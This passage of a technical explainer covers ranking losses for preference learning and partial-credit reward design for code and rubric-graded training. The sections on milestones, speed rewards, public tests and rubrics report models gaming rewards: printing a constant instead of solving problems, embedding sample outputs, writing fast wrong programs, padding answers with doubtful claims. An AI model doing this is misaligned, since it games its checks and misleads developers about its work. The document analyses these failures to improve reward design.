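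- Absolute rank differences, and a simple count of misplaced items, depend only on each item's probability of being in each place. The best ranking is the assignment of items to places with the lowest total expected error. Both favour A, B, C here.

The rule for squared differences follows from expanding the square. If mᵢ is item i's average rank and sᵢ is its predicted place, the expected penalty is Σ(sᵢ − mᵢ)² plus a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. By the swapping argument used for position rewards, sorting by average rank gives the smallest sum. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and Cheng proved the equivalent result for Spearman's rank correlation, a rescaled version of this penalty. They showed that sorting items by their total pairwise votes gives the best order. That total is the Borda count, so the best order under squared differences is the same as the Bradley-Terry fit's.

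Kendall's tau is likewise a rescaled version of Kendall's distance. Rewarding tau therefore favours the ranking A, B, C, while rewarding Spearman's correlation favours B, A, C, although the two measures look interchangeable.

Kendall's distance can also favour an impossible order, but only with four or more items. With three, an impossible order can at best tie with a possible one. Suppose the belief gives one third each to B, A, C, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, D, C. The ranking A, B, C, D is then impossible, but each of its neighbouring pairs is in the right order with probability two thirds, and its other pairs are certain to be right. Its average distance is 1, compared with 1.33 for each of the three possible rankings.

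Finding the best ranking under Kendall's distance is the same NP-hard problem as minimising pairwise disagreement. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) describes it as a version of the minimum feedback arc set problem, in which the goal is to remove all cycles from a network by deleting arrows with the smallest total weight. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Tutorial on Preference Learning*, describe a greedy method that repeatedly picks the item with the largest net preference over those remaining and comes within a factor of two of the best solution. Grading avoids this difficulty because it only requires comparing two given rankings.

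A method designed for one distance can do very badly on another. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking* (2018) compared methods on six benchmark datasets. A regression method designed around Kendall's distance achieved tau values between 0.86 and 0.97. The version designed to minimise the number of misplaced items scored between −0.36 and 0.26 on tau, though methods of that kind did best when measured by the number of misplaced items.

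### The Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking

A single ranking doesn't show the model's uncertainty, but reporting a separate probability for every possible ranking is impractical for long lists. Most methods therefore use the Plackett-Luce model, which needs only one number per item.

Give item i a positive *worth* wᵢ, which is e raised to the power of its score. The model builds a ranking from the top down. At each step, it chooses one of the remaining items with a probability proportional to its worth. The probability of a ranking is the product of these choices:

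P(A, B, C) = w_A/(w_A + w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_B + w_C)

If answers A, B and C have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A comes first with probability 0.5, and B then beats C with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, while B, A, C has probability 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.21. Sorting by worth always gives the most probable ranking. If a rater ranks only the best two of five answers, the probability of that partial ranking is the product of the first two choice probabilities.

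The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the observed ranking. Because this is a logarithmic score, it is strictly proper among the beliefs that the model can express. But the model can't express every belief. It gives each item one worth, and multiplying all the worths by the same factor changes nothing, so the model has only two free parameters for three items, whereas an arbitrary belief about their six possible rankings has five. For ten items, the counts are 9 and 3,628,799.

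For the 55/45 belief, the model should minimise

−0.55 log P(A, B, C) − 0.45 log P(B, C, A)

Setting the slopes to zero, with worths that add up to 1, gives 0.55/w_A = 1 + 0.45/(1 − w_B) and 1/w_B = 1 + 0.55/(1 − w_A). The solution is about 0.27 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.16 for C. At these worths, the impossible order B, A, C has the highest probability, 0.36. The two rankings that raters give have probability 0.21 each, and the other three orders share the remaining 0.22. The average penalty is 1.55. The honest probabilities would reduce it to 0.69, but no set of worths can produce them.

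The fit fails because Plackett-Luce requires the relative appeal of two items to stay the same at every step. In the example, 55% of raters choose A first and nobody chooses C first, but every rater who chooses B first then picks C over A.

Nagpal shows that this assumption is the same as one in the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. Under that model, one patient's risk of dying at any moment is a constant multiple of another's. Nagpal warns that real ratings of polarising subjects are likely to violate the assumption, as happens when many raters put an answer like A first and many others put it last.

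### Choosing a loss for the same rankings

Xia, Liu and colleagues introduced ListMLE in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (2008). It trains a scoring model on the Plackett-Luce loss. They proved that sorting by its scores gives the most probable ranking if the belief meets a condition. For a chain of pairs covering all the items, swapping a pair so that the better item falls below the other must always make a ranking less probable. The 55/45 belief breaks this condition because A, C, B has zero probability, but swapping A and B in it gives B, C, A, which has probability 0.45. For this belief, ListMLE produces the order B, A, C instead of the most probable ranking, A, B, C.

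ListNet, an earlier method from *Learning to Rank* (2007), uses the correct answer to give each item a target score. It then compares the probabilities implied by the target scores with those implied by the model's scores. Xia and colleagues object that ListNet can penalise a correct ranking when the model is more confident than the target scores imply. The target scores are often arbitrary if the data contain only an order.

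Developers can also split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss, or keep only the first choice. The table shows what a model learns from the same 55/45 split under each method, assuming unlimited data and a score that can be adjusted independently for each answer. The version of ListNet used here compares only the answers' probabilities of ranking first.

| Training signal | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Predicted share for A over B | Predicted share for A over C |
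|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings (ListMLE) | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 32% | 63% |
| All pairs | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 37% | 73% |
| First choices only | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 55% | 100% |
| ListNet, target scores 3, 2, 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 48% | 72% |
| ListNet, target scores 6, 4, 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 52% | 89% |

The true share is 55% in both comparisons. Training on full rankings doesn't make the predictions for A against B more accurate than training on pairs does. With ListNet, doubling the target scores changes which answer comes first, even though the target rankings stay the same.

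Three free worths can match any three first-choice probabilities, so the logarithmic loss is strictly proper for first choices from a fixed list. But the fitted worths are unreliable for anything else. They imply that everyone prefers A to C, although 45% of raters prefer C.

If the Plackett-Luce model is true, splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right scores with enough data. The probability that A ranks above B is then w_A/(w_A + w_B) however many other items are in the list, which is what the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that training on pairs and training on whole rankings both converge on the true scores in this case, when the scores are weighted sums of known features. They note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback,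 used the pairwise method.

Splitting rankings into pairs wastes data. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C, but the pairwise loss treats that third comparison as independent evidence. With enough data, the full-ranking loss has the smaller error. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full-ranking loss was more accurate with lists of four items, and that its advantage was larger with nine.

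### Whole rankings in preference optimisation

DPO extends easily to rankings. Developers use DPO's score for each answer in the Plackett-Luce loss. With two answers, the result is ordinary DPO.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested several losses on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. A judging model then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model trained with a Plackett-Luce loss on the top two answers won 47.7% of the time, against 38.5% for the model trained with DPO on all the pairs implied by the same top-two rankings. After correcting for answer length, the win rates were 40.1% and 33.0%.

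Including the second place added nothing, however. Plackett-Luce training on first choices alone had a win rate of 48.1%, or 41.3% after the length correction. Ordinary DPO with one pair per prompt nearly matched that corrected rate, at 41.2%. The large drop in performance from using all pairs therefore doesn't show that long rankings are better than a well-chosen pair.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) compares pairwise DPO with its Plackett-Luce version, which trains on whole rankings, after the same number of training steps. The test was how well the probabilities each model gave to five answers matched the target ranking. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, Spearman's correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise training and 0.113 after training on rankings. On two other models, training on rankings improved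 the correlation by only about 0.005. Pairwise training may also have covered fewer rankings in the same number of steps, since one ranking of five answers produces ten pairs.

### Errors in the observed rankings

Longer rankings are harder for raters, who may find it easy to choose the best answer but hard to order the fourth and fifth. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, corrupted training rankings of four answers and measured Kendall's tau on clean ones. They either swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings or moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table gives the results for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model.

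| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Plackett-Luce with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong answer first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping nearly tied items did little damage even when it affected every ranking. Putting the wrong item first did far more damage, because the first choice in the Plackett-Luce product involves the whole list. On a much smaller Qwen model with clean labels, training on pairs did slightly better than training on full rankings (0.298 against 0.288), so the advantage of rankings in the first row may not generalize.

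The correction adds 1 − ρ times the loss for the observed ranking to ρ times the loss for the worst possible ranking. The worst ranking is the reverse of the model's current order, so finding it takes only a sort. The table uses ρ = 0.05.

This makes the loss deliberately cautious, and it is no longer proper. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B. If (1 − ρ)p is above one half, the best prediction is (1 − ρ)p instead of p. With ρ = 0.1, a 70% share becomes 63%. When raters are unanimous, the best prediction is 90%, which stops the scores from growing without limit. When the majority is too small for (1 − ρ)p to reach one half, the best scores for A and B are equal.

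Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own answers, which the models generated during training and a reward model ranked. They measured the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Without the correction, moving from two answers to four slightly reduced this share, from 25.0% to 23.8% for the larger model. With the correction (ρ = 0.05), the share was 27.7% for pairs and 28.9% for lists of four. Most of the improvement came from the correction rather than the longer lists.

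### Separating groups of raters

Noise corrections don't help when the rankings are accurate but come from groups that disagree. A *mixture* of Plackett-Luce models gives each group its own worths and estimates each group's size. A two-group mixture can fit the 55/45 example as closely as desired if one group's worths strongly favour the order A, B, C and the other's favour B, C, A.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MoPLEx* that short rankings may not reveal the groups. Suppose half the raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each rater ranks only three of the answers, the data would be the same if the groups' rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In general, k groups can be impossible to identify from rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer. Identifying two groups can therefore require rankings of four items, unless the designer knows which rankings came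 from the same rater.

Li and colleagues lengthen each ranking by generating extra answers with the original model and placing them below the ones that raters ranked. They tested this on a dataset of four-answer rankings based on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, treating each criterion as a group. Their method matched 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, while mixtures of Bradley-Terry models matched about 27%, barely better than the 25% expected by chance.

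The method also put 75.0% of pairs in the right order. Removing one part at a time shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Pairs in place of full rankings | 71.6% |
| No generated answers | 70.7% |
| One group | 65.5% |

Separating the groups mattered most. Removing the generated answers lowered performance by only modestly more than the variation between training runs. The raters never saw those answers, so they can't add information about the raters, and any benefit must have another cause, such as steadier training. The method still did fairly well without them, although rankings of four items are too short to guarantee that it can identify four groups. Using one language model to score many prompts may supply information that a single list lacks.

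### Mallows models and other alternatives

A *Mallows model* starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less probable the further they are from it. The probability of a ranking at distance d from the centre is proportional to φ^d, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. For the usual distances, the normalising constant is the same for every centre, so minimising the logarithmic loss gives the centre with the smallest expected distance. The choice of distance therefore matters just as it did for a single predicted ranking. Kendall's distance gives the centre A, B, C, while squared rank differences give B, A, C.

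Tang and Feng use a less familiar distance, the *reverse major index*, because it gives simple formulas for choices from any list. For a full ranking, the distance is a weighted count of the neighbouring items that are in the opposite order to the centre, with more weight on reversals near the top. With three items, a reversal between the first two places adds 2 and one between the last two adds 1. The table compares the best fits to the 55/45 belief.

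| Ranking | Belief | Plackett-Luce | Mallows, Kendall | Mallows, reverse major index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Other two | 0 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.69 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.12 |

Both Mallows models make the most common ranking the most probable, but they underestimate the second group because they have only one centre. With Kendall's distance, two impossible rankings each get twice the probability of B, C, A because they are closer to the centre.

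The loss that Tang and Feng use in training loses even more of the belief. They replace the abrupt steps in the Mallows formula with smooth curves. For one pair with a score gap d in A's favour, the loss is then proportional to σ(−d) when a rater picks A and to σ(d) when a rater picks B. If a share p picks A, the average is proportional to

p − (2p − 1)σ(d)

For any majority, this keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. As with the hinge loss, a model trained with this loss can learn which answer most raters prefer, but not how many prefer it.

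In Tang and Feng's experiments on the Llama model, Mallows training on the top two answers had the highest win rate, 53.0%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary DPO. After the length correction, the rates were 42.0% and 41.2%, so much of the advantage came from longer answers. Ranking the top three or four answers instead of two brought no clear improvement.

Haldar and colleagues instead build one collection of answers weighted towards high ranks and another weighted towards low ranks, then train the model to favour answers that are more common in the first. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, one version beat the original model's answers 81.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for Mallows and 56.5% for Plackett-Luce training. Their proof that the method preserves the correct order assumes a single underlying order for each prompt, so it doesn't cover groups that disagree. With their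 weights, the 55/45 rankings make A about 1.05 times as common in the first collection as in the second, B about 3.95 times and C about 0.28 times, which again gives the order B, A, C.

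## Giving credit for passing some of the tests

A grader that runs a program can give partial credit for milestones such as compiling, running to the end, printing something or passing 7 of 10 tests. This credit helps a model that rarely writes a fully correct program. But a program that doesn't attempt the problem can still reach some of these milestones and earn more on average than a real attempt.

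### The case for milestones

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) had three open models write Python programs for competition problems. The best model produced valid Python 83.4% of the time but passed every test on only 14.3% of the problems. About 60% of the failed programs printed the wrong output. Another 25% printed nothing, and many of these computed a value but left out the print statement. An all-or-nothing reward gives these programs the same zero as programs with syntax errors.

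Their staged reward separates these cases. A program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Their trial was too small to show whether this helps. They tested each model on 20 problems, and the best run produced only one program that passed any tests. They left a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward for later work.

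Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, provide somewhat better evidence. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write machine-learning programs for 12 Kaggle contests. The natural reward is the contest score, but a program gets one only if every step works, from loading the data to saving the predictions. A second, frozen copy of the model therefore inserted print statements into each program to mark its progress. A complete failure earned −10, each marker that appeared in the output added 0.1, and a valid submission earned its contest score, usually between −1 and 1.

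On the three contests for which this comparison is reported, average scores rose faster with the markers than without them. Runs without markers were also more likely to produce no valid submission.

A program that reaches all five milestones without a valid submission earns at most about −9.5. A real attempt earns more on average if it has more than a 5% chance of producing a valid submission with a score of zero, even if its failures earn no milestone credit. A separate copy inserts the markers because otherwise the model could learn to print them without doing the work.

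### When a dummy program wins

Suppose a correct program earns 1, a program that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.2, and a program that crashes earns 0. On a hard problem, a real attempt succeeds 5% of the time, runs but fails 35% of the time, and crashes 60% of the time. Its average reward is

0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.12

A dummy program that only prints "0" always runs without crashing, so it earns 0.2. The grader is right that it ran, so the fault is in the scoring scheme.

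In general, let m be the credit for running, p the chance that a real attempt succeeds, and c the chance that it crashes. The attempt earns p + m(1 − p − c) on average, and the dummy earns m. The dummy therefore wins when

m > p/(p + c)

In the example, the limit is 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077. If the chance of success is 0.5%, the limit drops to about 0.008. Credit for running is therefore least safe on the hardest problems, where an extra signal would help most. It becomes safer as the model learns to avoid crashes. With a 20% chance of success and a 20% chance of a crash, the limit is 0.5.

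Sijwali and Saha's reward gives even more credit to a dummy program that prints a fixed string, which gets 0.6 for function. With the odds above, a real attempt averages 0.38 if the crashing programs are at least valid Python. The full reward weights function at 0.6 and security at 0.4. The one-line dummy has no security flaws, so it earns 0.76 out of 1.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of gaming when they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems from the contest site Codeforces in Lua, a less common programming language. In two runs, a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The table shows the share of problems solved, counting only fully correct programs. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of competition problems.

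| Reward | LiveCodeBench, in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, the model often called its answer a "draft", then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" instead of solving the problem.

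The gap on LiveCodeBench may be partly due to chance, since two other all-or-nothing runs with the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The gap on the Codeforces problems is much larger, although there are only 105 of them. Training with partial credit still improved the model, which had solved only 11.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems beforehand.

Their results also weaken the case for milestones, because learning started with the all-or-nothing reward even when the initial success rate was as low as 0.09%. For the languages the model was weakest in, they raised the success rate slightly by adding programming advice to the prompt, without changing the reward.

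### Credit for the share of tests passed

Rewarding a program for correct outputs is safer than rewarding it for running, because most dummy programs fail most tests. But it can still favour a program that the model has good reason to think is wrong. Suppose a simple method is sure to pass exactly seven of ten tests. A better method passes all ten with probability 0.6, but otherwise has a bug and passes none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the simple method gets 0.7 and the better one averages 0.6. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the simple method gets 0 and the better one still averages 0.6.

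Luo, Tan and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward to train DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 24,000 programming problems. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests sampled for its problem and 0 otherwise. They worried that partial credit would lead the model to print the answers to public tests or pass only the easy cases. DeepCoder solved 60.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. Because that model already solved many problems, an all-or-nothing reward was less likely to leave it without a training signal.

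*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded code for the share of tests it passed. Code that was missing or didn't compile scored −2. All other code scored five times the share of tests passed, so code that compiled but passed no tests scored 0. This training raised the LiveCodeBench score of their 14-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 67.5%.

They then inspected 700 programs that a model trained this way had written for 175 benchmark problems. Sixty (8.6%) showed signs of gaming. Of these, 56 contained the problem's sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a similarly crude guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general solution.

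Gaming therefore added almost nothing to the benchmark score. But the inspection doesn't show how often gaming earned credit during training, when the tests were different. It also didn't compare the model with one trained on an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell how much of the gaming came from partial credit.

Partial credit also helps when some tests are wrong. Wu and colleagues generated their tests automatically and took the most common output of several programs as the right answer. On real problems with known answers, this method gave the wrong output for 5.27% of tests. If these errors were independent, a correct program would fail at least one of 20 tests about two thirds of the time and get no credit under an all-or-nothing reward. If the reward were instead the share of tests passed, each wrong test would remove only one twentieth of the credit. Errors probably cluster in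 badly specified problems, which would make the all-or-nothing reward more reliable than this calculation suggests.

### Credit that rises steeply near completion

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, used a reward that gives little credit for early progress. The grader runs n tests in order and counts the number k that the program passes before its first failure. The reward is

(k/n)²

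They compared this reward with a linear one and an all-or-nothing one, using the same training data and a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in two LiveCodeBench sets.

| Reward | Version 5 (167 problems) | Version 6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
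| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The three rewards ranked in the same order when the model could revise its programs over up to 16 attempts, but in that setting the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward did slightly worse than the untrained one. Squared credit beat linear credit by only about two points on fewer than 200 problems, so that gain is less certain than the gain from all-or-nothing to partial credit.

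These results are compatible with those of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, who gave credit that a program could earn without reading the problem. Fu and colleagues required correct outputs, which such a program can produce only by luck.

Squaring also makes it less attractive to submit a program that is known to fail some tests. If the simple method in the earlier example passes the first seven of ten tests, it scores 0.49, less than the 0.6 for the better method. A program that passes a fifth of the tests scores 0.04 instead of 0.2, so an attempt with a 5% chance of full success has a higher expected score.

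Stopping the count at the first failure can matter more than squaring. Suppose a problem has yes-or-no answers, and half of its 20 tests, in random order, have the answer "no". A program that always prints "no" passes half the tests, so it would earn 0.5 if the reward were the share of tests passed and 0.25 if that share were squared. But it passes only about one test on average before its first failure, so stopping the count there reduces its average reward to about 0.05 under the linear formula and less than 0.01 under the squared one. The drawback is that the reward depends on the order of the tests, so a program that fails only the first test earns nothing.

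### Adding a reward for speed

Developers often want programs to be fast as well as correct, but adding a reward for speed can create another kind of dummy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on 3,741 programming problems. In one condition, half the reward was for passing every test and half was for running in under 60 milliseconds. In another, the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. The table gives the share of 185 held-out problems that at least one of four programs solved.

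| Reward | 1.7B model, 60 ms | 1.7B model, 3 ms | 4B model, 60 ms | 4B model, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 32.5% | 32.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Correctness and speed, half each | 9.6% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Speed credit only if correct | 35.5% | 33.5% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

When correctness and speed had equal weight, the models learned to write fast wrong programs. A program that exits at once always earns the half point for speed, while a slow attempt with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.3 points on average. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model with two behaviours, one that always earns the extra reward and one that aims for correctness. Idealised GRPO training ends with the first behaviour, wherever it starts, unless correctness is certain or the two goals always coincide.

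Giving speed a smaller weight may not reduce its influence on hard problems, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Suppose none of eight programs is correct, and two of them earn a bonus of w for speed. After GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, those two get a signal of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, whatever the size of w.

In an experiment on mathematics, Li and colleagues gave extra credit for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried for this credit, from 0.1 to 0.5. The larger model did not do this at 0.1, so a weight that works for one model may fail for another.

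The same arithmetic limits the other safeguards. Giving less credit for running without crashing makes no difference when every program in a group either crashes or runs but gives a wrong answer. Squared and linear credit also give identical signals when the programs in a group earn only two different scores, one of which is zero.

To fix this, Li and colleagues gave credit for speed only when the program was correct. A wrong program scored 0, a slow correct one 0.5, and a fast correct one 1. This removed the advantage of dummies. The larger model's programs also ran faster, averaging 434 milliseconds compared with 486 after training on correctness alone.

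The size of the bonus still matters, because a fast method scores higher on average if it is more than half as likely to be correct as a slow one. In a similar experiment that rewarded short answers to mathematics problems, the larger model's answers became 44% shorter, but the share of problems it solved in four attempts fell from 63.4% to 58.1%. With a smaller bonus, where a slow or long correct answer earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, a fast or short answer would have to be at least 90% as likely to be correct to score as well on average.

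### Hidden tests and protected behaviour

Tests shown to the model are a poor basis for credit. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing only the public tests, and the model often learned to write the expected answers into its program. Hiding the tests prevents this, but a program that always gives the same answer can still pass some of them by luck. Designers can check for such lucky passes by running a few dummy programs through the grader before training.

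When a model edits existing software, partial credit can also reward it for adding a feature while breaking something else. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) addresses both problems on 1,000 tasks, each requiring a change to a real code repository. One group of hidden tests checks the requested change, and all of them fail on the original code, so an agent that changes nothing earns nothing. A second group checks that existing features still work. The reward is the share of the first group that passes, but it drops to zero if any test in the second group fails. An agent that passes 3 of 12 new tests earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing features earns nothing.

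This rule encourages caution. Suppose an agent has safely met 11 of 12 requirements, each with one test, and would have a 10% chance of breaking something if it attempted the last. Stopping scores 0.917, while continuing scores at most 0.90 on average, so the agent scores higher by leaving the work unfinished. A designer who values complete work more could give the last requirement more weight.

Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on these tasks and 700 command-line tasks that had no tests of existing features. Its scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. They did not train a version without the zero-credit rule, so the results don't show how much the rule contributed. Before training, 84% of the model's failed attempts on DeepSWE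 kept every existing feature working, so the rule would have changed the reward for only a minority of them.

### Potential-based shaping

An agent that works in many steps can also game the credit it receives along the way. If it earns credit each time a failing test starts to pass, it can earn more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same feature. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of intermediate credit that avoids this problem.

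The designer gives every state s of the work a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a coding agent, this could be the share of tests that the current program passes. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a whole task, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this total, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best.

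For example, take γ = 1 and an agent that starts with no tests passing. It earns 0.4 for getting to 40% of the tests, loses 0.3 for breaking some and falling to 10%, and earns 0.9 for getting to 100%. These add up to 1, which the agent loses when it submits the program, leaving only the original reward for a correct program. A dummy program that passes 20% of the tests earns 0.2 and loses it on submission.

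Ng and colleagues also prove that any extra reward on state changes that doesn't have this form will change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows more about a particular task may still find another form that leaves its best policy unchanged.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, but any faults in that reward also remain. It doesn't guarantee that training a language model will find that policy. The result also depends on the agent giving back its credit at the end of the task. If a time limit ends the task before then, the agent can keep the credit for a half-finished program.

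It also doesn't help when a model writes a program in one go and gets a single reward at the end. There are no intermediate steps to reward, so the credit and the deduction cancel. They also cancel for an agent that takes many steps if the training algorithm gives every step the total reward for the whole task, as GRPO usually does. The potential can speed up learning only if the algorithm credits each step for what follows it. None of the coding studies described here tested it.

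## Giving credit by rubric

No test suite can check medical advice or a summary of a research field. For such tasks, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judging model checks one by one, and train on the resulting score. This can improve answers considerably. But most rubrics list what an answer should contain and deduct little or nothing for errors, so a model can score best by including every claim that might earn a point, however doubtful.

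### From criteria to a reward

Each question usually has its own rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, show part of one from RubricHub, a public collection of questions and rubrics. The question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the ionisation of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The judging model gives a yes or no for each criterion, and a program computes

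reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third would earn 14/23, or 0.61.

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and lowers the reward when the answer has it. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, has many of these criteria. One, for a user with a sore neck, takes 5 points off an answer that doesn't advise seeking help if symptoms such as numbness develop. That criterion penalises an omission, so it too gives the model a reason to add text.

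Large developers already use rubrics in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model describes rubric-guided training for tasks that are hard to verify, though companies often document such methods only in part.

### The penalty that keeps out a doubtful claim

Suppose a user asks which food is interfering with a medicine. The rubric gives 8 points for advising the user to ask a pharmacist, 6 for explaining how food can change a drug's effect, and 6 for naming the food responsible. The model can easily earn the first 14 points, but it assigns only 30% probability to grapefruit, 20% to dairy products and 10% to leafy greens, with the rest spread over many other foods.

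An answer that names no food earns 14 of 20 points, or 0.70. Naming grapefruit raises the expected reward to 0.79, because the claim earns 6 points 30% of the time and loses none otherwise. Adding dairy products raises it to 0.85, and then adding leafy greens raises it to 0.88. This is a fault in the scoring scheme, similar to the way recall rewards padding a list.

A penalty for false claims removes the incentive, as it does for wrong items on a list. If a true claim earns w points and a false one loses v, adding a claim with probability p pays only when pw exceeds (1 − p)v, which means that p is above v/(w + v). A designer who wants the model to leave out claims below a confidence of t therefore needs a penalty of

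v = w × t/(1 − t)

For a cutoff of 75% and a claim worth 6 points, the penalty is 18 points, the same three-to-one ratio that worked for marking single claims as true or false. Including grapefruit, at 30%, would then lower the expected score by 10.8 points.

To keep the confidence cutoff for including a claim the same, the penalty has to grow with the credit. If every false claim loses 18 points, the cutoff is 64% for a claim worth 10 points and 90% for a claim worth 2. A claim that no criterion mentions gets no credit even if it is true, so leaving it out is better if there is any doubt. The penalty also depends on how many errors the judge detects. If it detects only half of the false claims and gives the others no credit, the penalty has to double to 36 to keep the same cutoffs.

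Some rubric rewards replace negative totals with zero, which weakens the penalty for answers that are already poor. In the example, an answer with 14 points can lose no more than 14, so the cutoff drops from 75% to 70%. For an answer with only 2 points, it drops to 25%. The formula above avoids this by allowing negative rewards.

### Judges that give undeserved credit

The judge can also make mistakes. It might give the 6 points for a heading such as "Foods to avoid" with nothing under it, or for a sentence claiming that the answer names the food.

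Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such mistakes grow during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three other models.

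With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, may have occurred because once real improvement slows, random mistakes make up more of the new credit even if they are no more common than before.

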